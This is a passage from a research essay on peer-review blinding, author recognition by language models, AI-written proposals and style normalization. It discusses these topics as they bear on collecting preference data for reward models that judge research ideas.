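Hiding names has no consistent effect on the average score. In *The effects of blinding on the quality of peer review*, McNutt, Evans and colleagues (1990) sent each of 127 consecutive manuscripts at a medical journal to two reviewers, with the names removed from one randomly chosen reviewer's copy. Blinded reviewers scored the manuscripts' methods lower, but their recommendations did not differ from those of the other reviewers. Editors who didn't know which reviews were blinded rated the blinded reviews 3.5 out of 5 on average and the others 3.1. In later trials in Boudreau's review, the difference in review quality was about a tenth of a point, so blinding probably improves care and thoroughness less than the 1990 result suggests.

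Blank (1991), in *The Effects of Double-Blind versus Single-Blind Reviewing*, found a larger drop. The *American Economic Review* sent out odd-numbered submissions without names and even-numbered ones with them, about 1,500 in all. It accepted 10.6% of the papers that referees read without names and 14.1% of the others. In figures that Uchida takes from Blank's tables, the acceptance rate for authors at the five top-ranked departments was 28.2% with names and 29.5% without. For departments ranked 6 to 20, the rate fell from 20.9% with names to 13.4% without. These groups are small, and Blank had several possible explanations, including that referees recognized the most famous authors anyway.

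At the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, hiding names had the opposite effect. Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) sent the same paper to all the reviewers and got 221 reports back. Reviewers who didn't know who wrote it had about half the odds of recommending rejection. If the authors were not especially eminent, their names may have hurt them, as Inoua's name did in the laureate experiment.

The formula from Zhao and colleagues predicts that unknown authors gain what famous ones lose when names are hidden. Uchida and Nakamura and colleagues found instead that the favoured groups lost points and the others stayed where they were. This difference would matter a lot to a journal with a fixed standard of quality, but it matters little for preference data, because the gap between two items shrinks equally whether the famous author's score drops by 0.3 or the unknown author's rises by 0.3.

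The average score matters if some raters see names and others don't, because the blind raters may be stricter, as Blank's referees were. Forming each pair from one rater's scores removes this difference, as it does any other difference in leniency, as long as that rater worked under the same condition throughout.

### Evidence from a conference that changed its rules

Randomized trials of blinding seldom involve more than about 1,500 items. The machine learning conference ICLR publishes its reviews, which cover many more items but support weaker comparisons.

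In 2018 ICLR stopped showing reviewers the authors' names. Sun, Danfa and Teplitskiy (2021), in *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?*, analysed 5,027 submissions from the years around the change. They sorted each year's papers into thirds by how often other researchers had cited the authors. Scores for the most prestigious third fell after the switch, and scores for the other two thirds did not change significantly. No group's scores moved significantly between 2018 and 2019, when the policy stayed the same, which is evidence against a general drift in scores. The top third's acceptance rate held steady despite the lower scores. The conference accepted about half of its submissions in those years, so most of the affected papers probably scored high enough to be accepted without the advantage of their authors' names.

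Reviewers also disagreed more once the names were gone. Sun and colleagues suggest that names had given them an easy cue to agree on. Held-out agreement could fall for the same reason when a developer hides names, even if the labels improve. Anyone who chose between blind and named rating by comparing agreement would therefore risk choosing the biased method. In Uchida's experiment, the correlation between two reviewers of the same paper fell only slightly, from 0.26 with names to 0.23 without.

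In 2020 ICLR also cut its rating scale from ten values to four, and the link between prestige and acceptance weakened. Sun and colleagues think a coarse scale leaves reviewers less room to express a slight preference for a known author. This is a single before-and-after comparison, but the same concern may apply to forced choices between two proposals, where a slight preference settles every close call. Letting raters declare a tie may be the nearest equivalent to a coarse scale.

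Zhao and colleagues studied ICLR again in 2026, when the official policy still hid names but many authors had posted their papers online before review began. The researchers treated those papers as open, since reviewers could look up who wrote them, and compared them with papers that had not appeared online before the decisions. They had ratings for more than 18,000 submissions.

In both groups, ratings rose with the standing of the authors' institutions. On a scale from 0 to 10, the difference between the lowest and highest of ten tiers was about 0.45 points when authors were hidden and 0.64 when they were discoverable. By this estimate, visible names account for at most 30% of the advantage, and the rest reflects better papers or clues left in the text. The effect was strongest near the borderline for acceptance. The same situation arises when a reward model compares two proposals that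 are close in merit, which is also when a researcher's taste is most useful.

The estimate is rough. Authors who post early come from better institutions on average and may differ in other ways, so Zhao and colleagues regard the gap as an upper bound. But some reviewers of the open papers surely never looked up the authors, which biases the estimate downward. The difference was also not statistically significant when the researchers used only the first author's institution (p = 0.31).

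### Does hiding names select better research?

Boudreau finds no systematic improvement in raters' ability to pick good work in the trials that tested blinding. If names mostly misled raters, hiding them should have helped. In the *BMJ* study, Godlee and colleagues planted eight errors in the paper, and reviewers found about two on average whether or not they saw the names.

Pleskac and colleagues compared the scores with how the work turned out. They sent observers to the 108 accepted talks, and neither kind of score predicted a talk's quality, attendance or number of questions. Across all 530 submissions, the two kinds predicted eventual publication about equally well.

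Uchida checked citations after five years. A submission's rank in blind scores and its rank in named scores predicted its citation rank equally well, with a slope of 0.26 for each. Selecting by blind scores instead of named scores would have lowered citations by no more than about 5 per paper, or a tenth of a standard deviation.

Reviewers who saw authors' names predicted citations no better than blinded reviewers did. Citations partly reflect prestige, so knowing that an author is famous gives a reviewer an advantage in predicting them that is unrelated to the quality of the work. Equal performance despite this advantage favours blinding. Uchida similarly notes that the citation results may understate the benefit of blinding for true quality.

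Sun and colleagues found that papers ICLR rejected in 2018, when it hid authors' names, collected fewer citations over two years than papers it rejected in 2017. This may mean that blind reviewers made fewer mistakes about weak papers. But Sun and colleagues also suggest that reviewers may have become harsher on novel papers, because a well-known author's name can sometimes persuade them to take a chance on a risky idea. Novel work often takes longer to attract citations, so rejecting more of it would also lower the early citation counts of rejected papers.

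The strongest reason to worry about blinding in a dataset meant to capture taste is that it might remove one of the few protections unusual ideas have, though that protection only ever covered ideas from famous people. Hiding names also does nothing directly about consensus bias, because raters can still recognize a popular topic. Sun and colleagues did not test whether novel papers fared worse when names were hidden. A developer could test this cheaply by having separate groups of raters score the same unusual proposals with and without names.

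### What carries over to proposals rated for training data

Visible names should shift judgments of proposals too, since they do so for journal papers, two-page summaries, abstracts and grant applications. The size of the shift is harder to predict for a proposal of a few hundred words. *The present and future of peer review* (2025) reports that reviewers of medical conference abstracts who saw names favoured prestigious institutions in the United States and other English-speaking countries. *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review of abstracts* reports only weak evidence of such bias. It also describes an experiment in which 899 US professors of public health each rated four abstracts. Changing the authors' country from a low-income to a high-income one made the professors more likely to recommend one of the four to a colleague, but did not affect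 how strong they thought the evidence was.

Azoulay and colleagues' finding about uncertain quality suggests that knowing who the author is affects ratings of proposals more than ratings of finished papers. But people who rate proposals for a dataset have fewer reasons to care who wrote them. In a second experiment at the same conference, Uchida asked reviewers what they expected from each submission. Much of the student gap came from beliefs about who would give a good talk, which doesn't matter for a written proposal. The advantage of top institutions did not come from those beliefs or from reviewers' predictions of citations and publication, so it is the effect most likely to reappear in a dataset.

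The laureate experiment is best read as an upper bound on the prestige effect, because few proposals come from Nobel laureates. The experiments with ordinary submissions suggest that the effect is smaller than the noise in a single rating. Pleskac and colleagues found that only 40% of the top-rated submissions were the same under the two kinds of review, and they attribute part of the difference to noise. Uchida estimates that switching to blind scores would replace 30% of the accepted papers, with noise responsible for 25 of those 30 percentage points.

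A developer who collects one rating per proposal would notice little change after hiding the writers' names, because noise in the individual ratings obscures the effect of prestige. But a reward model trained on thousands of these ratings averages out much of the noise, while the prestige effect remains. It makes sense to hide the names from the first rating onward, because by the time the bias shows up in the pooled scores, the developer will already have paid for the biased labels.

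## Whether authors stay hidden, and what is lost when they do

Critics of authorship blinding argue that it fails because raters can often tell who wrote a proposal from its topic, citations or style. They also argue that it discards evidence, because a researcher's record helps predict whether a project will go well. Preference datasets add a problem that journals rarely had to consider, because a language model may have written the proposal, and blinding then has to hide whether the author was a person.

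### How often raters recognize the author

Leakage is the share of cases in which raters identify a hidden author. *The effects of blinding on the quality of peer review* reports that blinding succeeded for 73% of reviewers in a 1990 trial at a medical journal, so leakage was 27%.

Computer science conferences have similar or lower rates. Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022) cite a survey of three double-blind conferences in which 14% to 30% of reviews contained a guess at the authors. Between 72% and 85% of those reviews named at least one author correctly, so roughly 10% to 26% of all reviews identified an author. The true rate may be higher, since some reviewers may have guessed without saying so.

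If raters who recognize a famous group add the full 0.3 to its proposal and other raters add nothing, the average bonus with 27% leakage is 0.27 × 0.3, or about 0.08. Blinding would then remove nearly three quarters of the prestige effect.

That average is too optimistic if raters recognize famous groups more often than obscure ones, because the famous groups are the ones with a bonus to collect. Say a quarter of the proposals come from famous groups, and raters identify 60% of those but only 16% of the rest. Leakage is still 27% overall, but the famous groups keep a bonus of 0.18. The difference grows when a developer averages 100 raters and stores only the winner of each pair:

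| Raters who recognize the famous group | Bonus left in the average | Chance that its proposal beats an equally good one |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 50% |
| 27% | 0.08 | 72% |
| 60% | 0.18 | 90% |
| 100% | 0.30 | 98% |

The real imbalance among human raters may be smaller than the gap between 60% and 16%. At ICML, a large machine learning conference, Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues found that reviewers had already seen about 11% of preprints from the ten top-ranked institutions and 7% of those from other institutions. At a smaller conference on economics and computation, the figures were 22% and 18%. But reviewers can also recognize authors without having seen the preprint.

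Wrong guesses can also bias scores. In the three-conference survey, 15% to 28% of the reviews with a guess got every name wrong. A rater who wrongly credits a proposal to a famous laboratory may raise its score. If that happens, the reward model learns to favour whatever made the proposal look like that laboratory's work.

More than a third of the reviewers who answered anonymous surveys at the two 2021 conferences admitted to searching online for a paper they were reviewing. Developers can keep such searches from revealing authors by using proposals that nobody has posted online. They can also measure how often raters recognize authors, with little extra effort, by asking raters to name the likely author after scoring each proposal.

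### What language models can recognize

Raters no longer have to rely on memory to identify authors. In 2022, automating this took a specially trained system. *Cracking Double-Blind Review* (Bauersfeld, Romero and colleagues, 2022) describes a neural network that attributed up to 73% of papers correctly, but it chose among at most 2,000 authors and could use the names in the bibliography.

By late 2026 a general-purpose model could do something similar without special training. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 single texts, with no web access and no list of candidates. The model named an author of 46% of new language-processing papers, excluding those a detector labelled AI-written. It also named the reviewer for 55% of 15,136 anonymous ICML reviews. The text and authorship of these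 reviews had never been public, so the model can't have memorized the answers.

A description of the research problem can be enough to identify an author. Desai and colleagues showed another model, Claude Opus 5.5, only the titles and abstracts of 34 recent papers. For each paper, they asked it to name two researchers who work on the problem, and told it they were not asking who wrote the paper. At least one of the two was an author for 53% of the papers. The rate was 12% when the model saw only five topic keywords, and 76% when it saw the full text and was asked directly who wrote it. A proposal of a few hundred words is closer to an abstract than to a full paper, so a current model could perhaps name an author for half of the proposals written by established researchers in such a field.

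Paraphrasing a paper does little to hide who wrote it. When a model rewrote the papers to disguise their authors' style, Opus 5.5's accuracy at identifying authors fell only from 35% to 31%. Paraphrasing the study's private peer reviews lowered it from about 41% to 15%, probably because a paper's topic helps identify its authors, while a reviewer writes about someone else's work.

Models recognize well-known people far more easily. Desai and colleagues asked Fable 5.2 how familiar it was with each ICML reviewer's name. It identified the reviewer for 76% of reviews by people it rated as very familiar and for none of those by people it rated as unknown. This is an extreme form of the uneven leakage in the example above.

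Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, found almost no such difference. They gave an older open model a title, an abstract and five possible authors from the same field. It ranked the true author first 42% of the time, against 20% for guessing, and did about equally well whether that author was the paper's most or least published. The task probably explains the contrast, since choosing from a list requires only some idea of what each candidate works on, while naming an author unprompted requires knowing that the person exists. A rater in a small field may already have such a list in mind.

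Twenty graduate researchers tried the same task on five papers each and put the true author first only 11% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The wrong candidates may often have looked more plausible than the right one, so comparing the model with these researchers may exaggerate its advantage.

Recognition also affects the reward model, which usually starts as a language model trained on millions of papers. Blind labels contain no bonus for fame, except where authorship leaks, so training does not teach the model one. But if well-known groups write better proposals on average, a model that recognizes their work can score the group instead of the idea and still look accurate on held-out pairs. A developer can check for this by running an attribution model over the blinded proposals, then comparing the reward model's errors on proposals whose authors the attribution model can and cannot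 identify. Fable 5.2 was right 87% of the time when it reported a confidence of 25% or more, so its confident answers would be accurate enough for this check.

### A name as evidence

Suppose blinding worked perfectly. Would the labels be better? A rater who reads a proposal gets a noisy impression of its merit. If she also knows how good the author's earlier proposals were, she can improve on that impression by combining the two:

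best estimate = k × (average rating of the text) + (1 − k) × (average merit of the author's earlier proposals)

where k = V / (V + N/n)

Here V is the variance in merit among one author's proposals, N is the variance of one rater's noise, and n is the number of raters. If V and N are equal, a single rater should give half the weight to the author's record. This is the best case for showing names, because a developer who hid them and collected one rating per proposal would ignore half of the useful information.

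By the same formula, nine independent raters raise k to 0.9, so the author's record should get only a tenth of the weight. More readings of the text can therefore replace most of what raters would learn about the idea from the author's name, but not what they would learn about execution. A plan for a difficult experiment won't show whether its author has made the technique work before, however many people read it.

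Raters would also have to weigh an author's track record correctly, and the evidence that they do is weak. In the trials by Uchida and by Pleskac and colleagues, reviewers who saw names predicted citations or publication no better than blinded reviewers did. Those trials used conference submissions, though, for which much of the work is usually finished. A track record should matter more when none of the work has been done.

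Reviewers were never likely to predict much better, whatever they were shown. Boudreau argues that they can only forecast merit, even for a finished paper, because importance and generality become clear later. He expects scores to track later results loosely, especially near the frontier of knowledge. A trial with a few hundred submissions could therefore miss a modest but real benefit from showing reviewers the authors' names.

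A developer training a reward model can avoid much of this dispute by deciding what the score is for. A funding agency has good reason to care about applicants' records because it is choosing a team as well as an idea. A model that generates ideas has no record, and whoever uses its ideas will choose who carries them out, so raters should judge each of its ideas as if the same competent people would do the work.

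Baig and colleagues used wording of this kind when they asked language models to compare TASTE proposals. For tractability, they asked which project "a competent two-person team" was more likely to complete within the fellowship programme's limits. For importance, they asked which project's results would matter more if both were completed as described. Either question would work for human raters too.

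Holding the team constant leaves out information that matters when only certain teams could carry out an idea well, such as an experiment that needs a very large computing cluster or an instrument that three laboratories own. A developer can state the available resources in the proposal without naming anyone, although that may narrow the possible authors to a few famous groups. Alternatively, the developer can collect two scores. Raters first score the idea blind, and once that score is final, they see who the authors are and estimate the chance that this team will succeed. The reward model trains on the first score, which keeps the value of the team's record and any prestige bias out of the training data. The second score is for anyone who needs to choose a team.

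### When the author may be a model

The same reasoning applies to whether a person or a model wrote a proposal. If model-written ideas usually turn out worse, their origin is legitimate evidence of their quality. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025) tests this by having people carry out ideas from both sources and reviewers score the results. Human ideas scored significantly higher on excitement, effectiveness, soundness and overall quality, though not on novelty, when each of the 181 reviews was counted separately. No difference was significant when each of the 43 ideas was counted once. The second analysis is safer because reviews of the same project are not independent, but 43 ideas are too few to rule out a real difference.

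Baig and colleagues ran a small blind trial before they built TASTE. In December 2025 they generated 40 proposals on AI control, the study of keeping AI systems safe even if they try to misbehave. One of the three researchers read all 40 and shortlisted three, and the other two researchers chose two of those. After reformatting and minor style edits, they entered both in the first selection round for Anthropic's January 2026 fellowship programme, against proposals by researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute. One came last and the other 37th out of 74, and nobody noticed that a model had written either of them.

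Two proposals are too few to show how good model-written ideas are, and experienced people judged these the best two of 40. The trial does show that a model's proposal can pass in a real selection round when nobody is looking for one. Baig and colleagues attribute this partly to real quality and partly to the limits of reviewers who have up to 30 minutes per proposal.

Raters also compared model-written proposals with paraphrased human ones, and each side won about half the time. But the raters agreed with each other only about half the time. Ratings that are mostly noise split about evenly even when one side is better, so the result doesn't show whether the two kinds of proposal are equally good.

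Raters asked to look for AI writing can often identify it. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 32 one-page proposals for eight physics projects. For each project, a human expert wrote one proposal and language models wrote three. All the proposals followed the same template, and ChatGPT had corrected the grammar of the human ones. Four senior physicists correctly identified 79% of the AI-written proposals and 72% of the human ones. They suspected AI when a plan looked too clean, had round-number timelines or cited nothing, and they took specific citations and odd jargon as signs of a human author.

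The raters judged 79% of the AI-written proposals and 28% of the human ones to be AI-written. If that belief lowers a proposal's score by d points, AI-written proposals lose 0.79d on average and human ones 0.28d, a gap of 0.51d. Leaving off the label would then remove only about half of the penalty that an accurate label would impose. In this study there may have been no penalty to remove, since the physicists gave the two kinds of proposal almost identical scores, 3.51 and 3.52 out of 5. They also guessed the origin before they scored, which could have drawn their attention to it, so it would be better to have raters score first.

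There is little evidence on how an "AI-written" label affects people's ratings of research. Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, knew of no study that had tested whether a statement about AI use, by itself, changes a human reviewer's rating. They describe a related experiment by Akpinar and colleagues that showed no sign of a penalty, at least for abstracts. Machine learning experts rated human-written, AI-generated and AI-edited abstracts. Experts who knew how each abstract was produced rated all three types higher than experts who had to guess, and they chose the AI-edited version most often.

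In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) gave 254 readers short stories that were randomly labelled as human-written, labelled as AI-written, or left unlabelled. The labels had no reliable effect on ratings of creativity, originality or enjoyment. But readers believed the "human" stories had taken far longer to write, and those who inferred more effort enjoyed a story more. Raters might also treat effort as a sign of merit in research proposals, which would be a reason to leave the label off even though it didn't reliably change ratings of the stories.

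Raters might catch more invented methods if they know that a model wrote the proposal. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) notes that people often report reading AI-generated text more critically and checking its facts. A developer can get some of that benefit by telling raters that the pool contains both human-written and model-written proposals, without saying which is which, so that they check them all with the same suspicion.

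Language models acting as raters do respond to such labels. Leysen and colleagues took 150 conference submissions and changed only the statement of how the authors had used AI. All six AI reviewers gave lower average ratings when the statement credited AI with all the work. Three gave significantly lower ratings when it described an AI agent that had planned and run the experiments, and none changed its ratings significantly when it described help with writing or code. Leysen and colleagues also mention a study by Chae and colleagues in which telling a model that a research proposal was its own, or another model's, shifted its ratings.

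Without any label, AI reviewers can favor AI writing. In the physics study, Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro identified the origin of all 32 proposals and scored the AI-written ones about a point higher than the human ones. Hiding the label from an AI judge would therefore remove the penalty but not the preference for AI writing.

A reward model will probably also be able to detect a text's origin, even if a person rewrites it. Desai and colleagues found that Fable 5.2 recognized the source of the ideas in 98% of stories that people had written in their own words from a model's ideas. If human raters mark down proposals that seem AI-written, the reward model can learn to do the same. A uniform penalty on AI-written text would cancel when the reward model compares two outputs of one generator, but the outputs may still differ in the cues that raters use, such as the number of citations,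 the roughness of the prose or the strangeness of the jargon. Training would then reward the generator for looking human, whatever the quality of its ideas.

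## Evening out the writing

Raters who don't know who wrote a proposal can still be swayed by how well it is written. If they mistake good prose for a good idea, they will favour a group with a paid editor over a student writing in a third language. Developers can try to prevent this with style normalization, which means rewriting or templating all the proposals so that they differ in content but as little as possible in wording, length and polish.

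### What better prose does to a rating

Feld, Lines and Ross (2023), in *Writing Matters*, tested the effect of writing directly. They collected 30 papers by 22 economics PhD students in New Zealand, only four of them native English speakers. Two professional editors spent about six hours on each paper, mostly on the title, abstract and introduction. Thirty economists then judged ten papers each, five in the original version and five in the edited one, and nobody saw both versions of the same paper. Editing changed their judgments as follows:

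| Economists' judgment | All papers | Poorly written originals | Well-written originals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality, in standard deviations | +0.20 | +0.29 | +0.12 |
| Chance of accepting the paper for a conference, in points | +8.4 | +11.1 | +5.8 |
| Chance that a good journal will publish it, in points | +4.1 | +5.1 | +3.0 |

The gains look larger for papers that started out badly written, though that difference could be due to chance. The economists spent a median of four and a half minutes on each paper, so the result applies best to quick judgments like those most people make when rating proposals for a dataset.

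Differences between papers and between raters explain about 65% of the variation in the quality scores, which leaves noise of roughly two thirds of a standard deviation in a single rating. Editors who knew no economics therefore produced a gain of about 0.3 times one rater's noise, the same as the prestige bonus for famous laboratories in the earlier examples.

The economists also don't seem to have noticed that the writing influenced them. Only six of the 30 guessed that the study was about writing. Writing experts rated the edited papers 0.60 standard deviations better written, but the economists rated them only 0.20 better written. Raters who are told to concentrate on the concepts, as in TASTE's guide, have to correct for an influence they may not be aware of.

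An older experiment points the other way. Feld and colleagues describe a 1980 study in which Armstrong rewrote the conclusions of four management papers, and academics thought less of the easier versions. Four papers are weak evidence, but some fields may take difficult prose as a sign of depth. Results on non-native English are more consistent. *Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) cites preliminary evidence that reviewers rate the same abstract lower when its English reads like a non-native speaker's. It also cites a study of submissions to the medical journal *Stroke*, where papers from non-English-speaking countries received lower scores even after adjustment for other differences.

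Prestige bias can persist under authorship blinding through differences in writing quality. Suppose well-edited prose raises a proposal's score by 0.3, and 70% of proposals from famous groups have it, against 30% of the rest. Raters who don't know the authors' names will then score the famous groups 0.12 higher on average for equally good ideas (0.3 × 0.7 − 0.3 × 0.3).

### What AI editing has done to the signal

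Feld and colleagues call writing an important part of a paper's quality, and a muddled proposal sometimes comes from a muddled plan. A developer who evens out the writing therefore loses some evidence, but that evidence is weaker now that language models have made good prose easy to produce.

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, analysed 2.1 million preprints. They measured writing complexity by sentence length and syllables per word, then checked which preprints posted since 2023 had reached a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers that showed no sign of AI help, but a lower chance among papers that a detector marked as AI-assisted. They found the same reversal for promotional language, and in the relationship between complexity and reviewers'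 scores for 7,243 submissions to the ICLR conference.

These are correlations, and the detector was applied only to abstracts, so it surely missed authors who reworked the model's text. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) examines 69,209 health informatics articles and reaches a milder conclusion, that AI-assisted writing is not simply a mark of lower quality. Those articles had all been published, so the sample excludes the weak manuscripts that reviewers rejected.

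Polished writing still impresses experts, even if polish is now a weaker sign of quality. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, Miletić and Falk (2026) had 20 specialists in language processing compare passages by human authors with model-improved versions. Overall, the specialists found the improved versions more understandable and more exciting, though they also expressed negative attitudes toward language models. People who rate research ideas often score them on excitement.

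If every author used the same model as an editor, the writing might even out without the developer's help. It may already have evened out a little, since non-native speakers use these tools more, according to a study cited in *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026). Kusumegi and colleagues worry that as prose becomes a poor guide to quality, reviewers may rely more on the author's pedigree and institution. That is a reason to hide authors' names as well as even out the writing.

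The case for letting raters treat clear writing as evidence of a good idea is weakest when the data will train a generator. A student's clear paragraph may reflect months of thought, but a language model can write equally clearly about its best and worst ideas.

### Templates, summaries and length limits

The lightest kind of normalization changes only a paper's formatting. *Towards a Medical AI Scientist* (2026) removed the templates, fonts and layouts from 15 published papers before ten experts rated them alongside five AI-written ones. This left the wording unchanged, so differences in polish remained.

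Some studies go further and put every idea into a fixed template. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gives each idea, human or AI, the same five slots: the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the proposed approach and the research plan. *ResearchStudio-Idea* (2026) uses a title, a motivation of 259 to 330 words and a method of 449 to 866 words. These ranges match papers chosen for talks at ICLR. It also requires every method to include equations and explain each one, so that no idea wins just by looking more technical.

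Templates suit some ideas better than others. A plan to build a dataset or interview scientists has no natural equation, so if the template requires one, the author must add unnecessary math or leave the idea out of the pool. If only conventional ideas fit the template, it creates a bias toward consensus, and the raters never see the ideas it excluded.

Another problem arises when one source is more candid than the rest. In *ResearchStudio-Idea*, one system is the only source that flags the design choices it has left open. The researchers removed these flags before judging because they would have imposed what they call an "honesty tax". That makes the comparison fairer, but it also hides information a careful rater would want. A developer could instead give every proposal a slot for its least certain step, so that no source is penalised more than the others for candour.

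Extraction discards the author's text altogether. *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) reduces each economics paper to a paragraph of 120 to 150 words, in a format that Gong, Li and Zhou developed for their work on publication records. The paragraph covers five things in order:

1. the phenomenon under study
2. the gap in existing knowledge
3. the research question
4. the identification strategy, meaning how the study would separate cause from coincidence
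5. the claimed contribution

Extraction removes almost all of the original style. It also removes most of the detail a rater would need to tell whether the plan could work, so it suits judgments of a question's importance better than judgments of its feasibility.

Length limits counter raters' tendency to reward longer write-ups, but compression can make a text hard to follow. For TASTE, a model expanded each proposal to 400–500 words and then compressed it into a 200–250-word format. It did this ten times per proposal, and a model judge picked the best version. Baig and colleagues traced nearly a quarter of the disagreements they classified to misreadings and confusing text. Compression may have caused some of these. A uniform format that people misread reduces bias but adds noise, which is a bad tradeoff when only a few people rate each item.

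### Rewriting by a neutral model

A model can also keep the whole proposal and change only the wording. *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough* (2026) gives milder and stronger instructions for rewording sentences from peer reviews. The milder version removes the first person, abbreviations, emphatic adjectives and hedges, and aims for 12 to 25 words per sentence. The stronger version keeps only the core observation as a plain statement of fact, so advice to add ablations (experiments that remove one component at a time) becomes a statement that the paper has none.

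Removing hedges from a research proposal would be a mistake because hypotheses would read like results. For example, "this may reduce errors" would become "this reduces errors". Hedges also strongly affect language models, and most reward models start as language models. Macharla Vasu and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 write a confident and a cautious version of 504 conference submissions, with instructions not to change the scientific content. Six other models then reviewed both versions.

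All six models gave the confident version the higher score more often than the cautious one, by a factor of 1.3 to 7. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have accepted 21% of the papers only in the confident version and 3% only in the cautious one. Most of this gap looks like a penalty for hedging. The cautious versions had 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words, against 1.5 in the originals, and all six models scored them lower than the originals. Only two models scored the confident versions significantly higher than the originals. A rewriter that hedges some proposals more than others could therefore introduce a new bias while removing an old one.

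*TIGER* builds a rewriter into the training of its idea generator. Each round works like this:

1. The generator writes eight ideas for a research request.
2. A frozen language model, meaning one that training leaves unchanged, rewrites each idea in plain, restrained language. It removes hype such as "paradigm-shifting" and certainty that the text doesn't support. Its instructions forbid it to add contributions, strengthen the novelty, or turn hypotheses into findings, and they tell it to preserve calibrated uncertainty.
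3. The reward model, which has learned one researcher's taste, scores the rewritten idea.
4. Another frozen model checks the original text for faithfulness, novelty, feasibility, significance and coherence, and subtracts up to one point for each. Format errors cost two points. Length costs nothing up to 2,000 characters, then rises to two points at 4,000.
5. Training makes the ideas with the higher totals more likely.

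A more excited tone should then do little to raise the generator's reward. The penalties for length and format are not a new idea. Gehrmann recounts that people training translation and summarization systems also added hand-made reward terms, after their generators learned to write clumsy text that scored well on word overlap.

The researchers whose ratings trained *TIGER*'s reward models apparently read the ideas as the language models had written them. If so, their labels still reflect any influence the prose had on their judgment. Rewriting the ideas at scoring time is then like putting the same placeholder name on every proposal, and it works only to the extent that the reward model has separated polish from content. The rewritten ideas are also plainer than the text the model learned from, which may make its scores less reliable.

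The evidence that rewriting helps is weak. The researchers trained one version of the generator without it, and GPT-5.6 Terra, a language model, compared the two versions' ideas for 76 requests. Terra chose the full system's idea 45 times and the other version's 31 times. If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur about 14% of the time, so the result is not significant at the 5% level. If the full system's true win rate is 59%, a study would need about 230 comparisons to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Removing the quality checks had a much larger effect. The full system beat the version without them 69 times out of 76.

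The test may also understate the benefit. Both versions worked from a prompt that already asked for plain, restrained language, so the rewriter had less to remove. And if Terra, like other models, prefers confident prose, it would have favoured the version without rewriting. On the other hand, the reward model was trained on Terra's ratings, so a win shows that the ideas matched Terra's preferences but gives little evidence of whether human researchers would have preferred them.

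### Adjusting for style in the reward model

A developer can instead leave the text alone and correct for style statistically. The usual way is to add a term to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(r(A) − r(B) + β × [style(A) − style(B)])

Here style is a measured feature, such as word count or hedges per 1,000 words, and β is how strongly raters respond to it. After training, the developer drops the style term and scores new proposals with r alone. This method leaves the proposals unaltered and keeps unusual ideas in the pool.

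But r is a neural network that reads the text, so it can also pick up length and hedging. If long proposals win more often, the data fit equally well whether β or r accounts for it, so dropping the style term may remove none of the effect. The experiment by Feld and colleagues suggests a solution. The developer randomly assigns raters to see either the original or an edited version of the same proposal. Since the idea is the same, the difference in scores must come from the editing. The developer can then fix β at that value while training r.

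Estimating β from existing records instead would be risky. Kusumegi and colleagues found that complexity predicts publication in opposite directions for human-written and AI-assisted papers, so a single coefficient would describe neither group. The method also corrects only for measured features. Length partly reflects merit, because a difficult experiment takes more words to explain.

### What rewriting can change

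Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, gave three language models 86 student essays about self-driving cars. One student had written that the benefits didn't outweigh the drawbacks, so perhaps America wasn't ready. A model told to fix only the grammar wrote that the drawbacks didn't outweigh the benefits, and dropped the "perhaps". When the students revised their own essays, the changes in meaning were small and went in many directions. The models made larger changes, and all of them moved the essays in the same direction.

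In a dataset of proposals, an edit like that would leave the rater judging an idea that nobody proposed. Rewriting that shifts texts in a common direction is also a risk for unusual ideas, because a rewriter may restate a strange claim as the nearest familiar one and so add to the consensus bias.

That study used small models and also gave them experts' comments on the essays' content, which may have led to larger changes. Careful instructions seem to help. In the rewrites by Macharla Vasu and colleagues, 57% to 80% of sentences stayed identical to the originals, and an automatic measure of factual consistency ranged from 0.90 to 0.98 out of 1. But this measure, taken over a whole paper, would barely change if the meaning of one sentence were reversed.

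Standardizing the writing also seems to preserve most differences between ideas. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) compared product ideas from people with ideas from GPT-4. GPT-4's ideas resembled one another more than people's did. After a model rephrased all the ideas in one style, 80% to 90% of that gap remained, so most of it came from the ideas' topics and the rest from style.

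Every rewriter has its own style, and proposals that start closer to that style change less. When a rater compares two proposals that started at different distances from it, the effects of rewriting don't cancel out. An idea from a language model may pass through a rewriter almost unchanged, while a human proposal loses its examples, emphasis and perhaps part of its argument.

Baig and colleagues ran into a version of this problem in a side comparison of model-written proposals with paraphrased human ones, which ended in an even split. They had adjusted their prompts so that the proposals, all about 500 words long, were similar in style. They suspected that this constraint had unfairly favoured the model, because it also limited which ideas could fit the style. Removing the cases where they thought the model had benefited didn't change the result. But the raters agreed with each other only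 about half the time, so the comparison doesn't show whether the constraint mattered.

### Checking that the idea survived

The best way to check that editing has kept a paper's meaning is to ask the author. Feld's editors sent each paper back to the student who wrote it, with questions and a request to confirm that the meaning was intact. They made the student's corrections and asked again about any substantial changes. Feld, the economist on the team, checked that the students hadn't used this step to improve the content.

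For many datasets the author is unavailable, or is a language model. A second reader from the same field, who won't be rating the proposals, can then compare the two versions. It helps to do this in a fixed order:

1. Read only the rewrite, and write down its question, its hypothesis, its method and the result that would count against it.
2. Read the original and note anything that has disappeared, anything new, and any claim that has become stronger or weaker.
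3. Restore what was lost, or drop the proposal if it can't survive the format.

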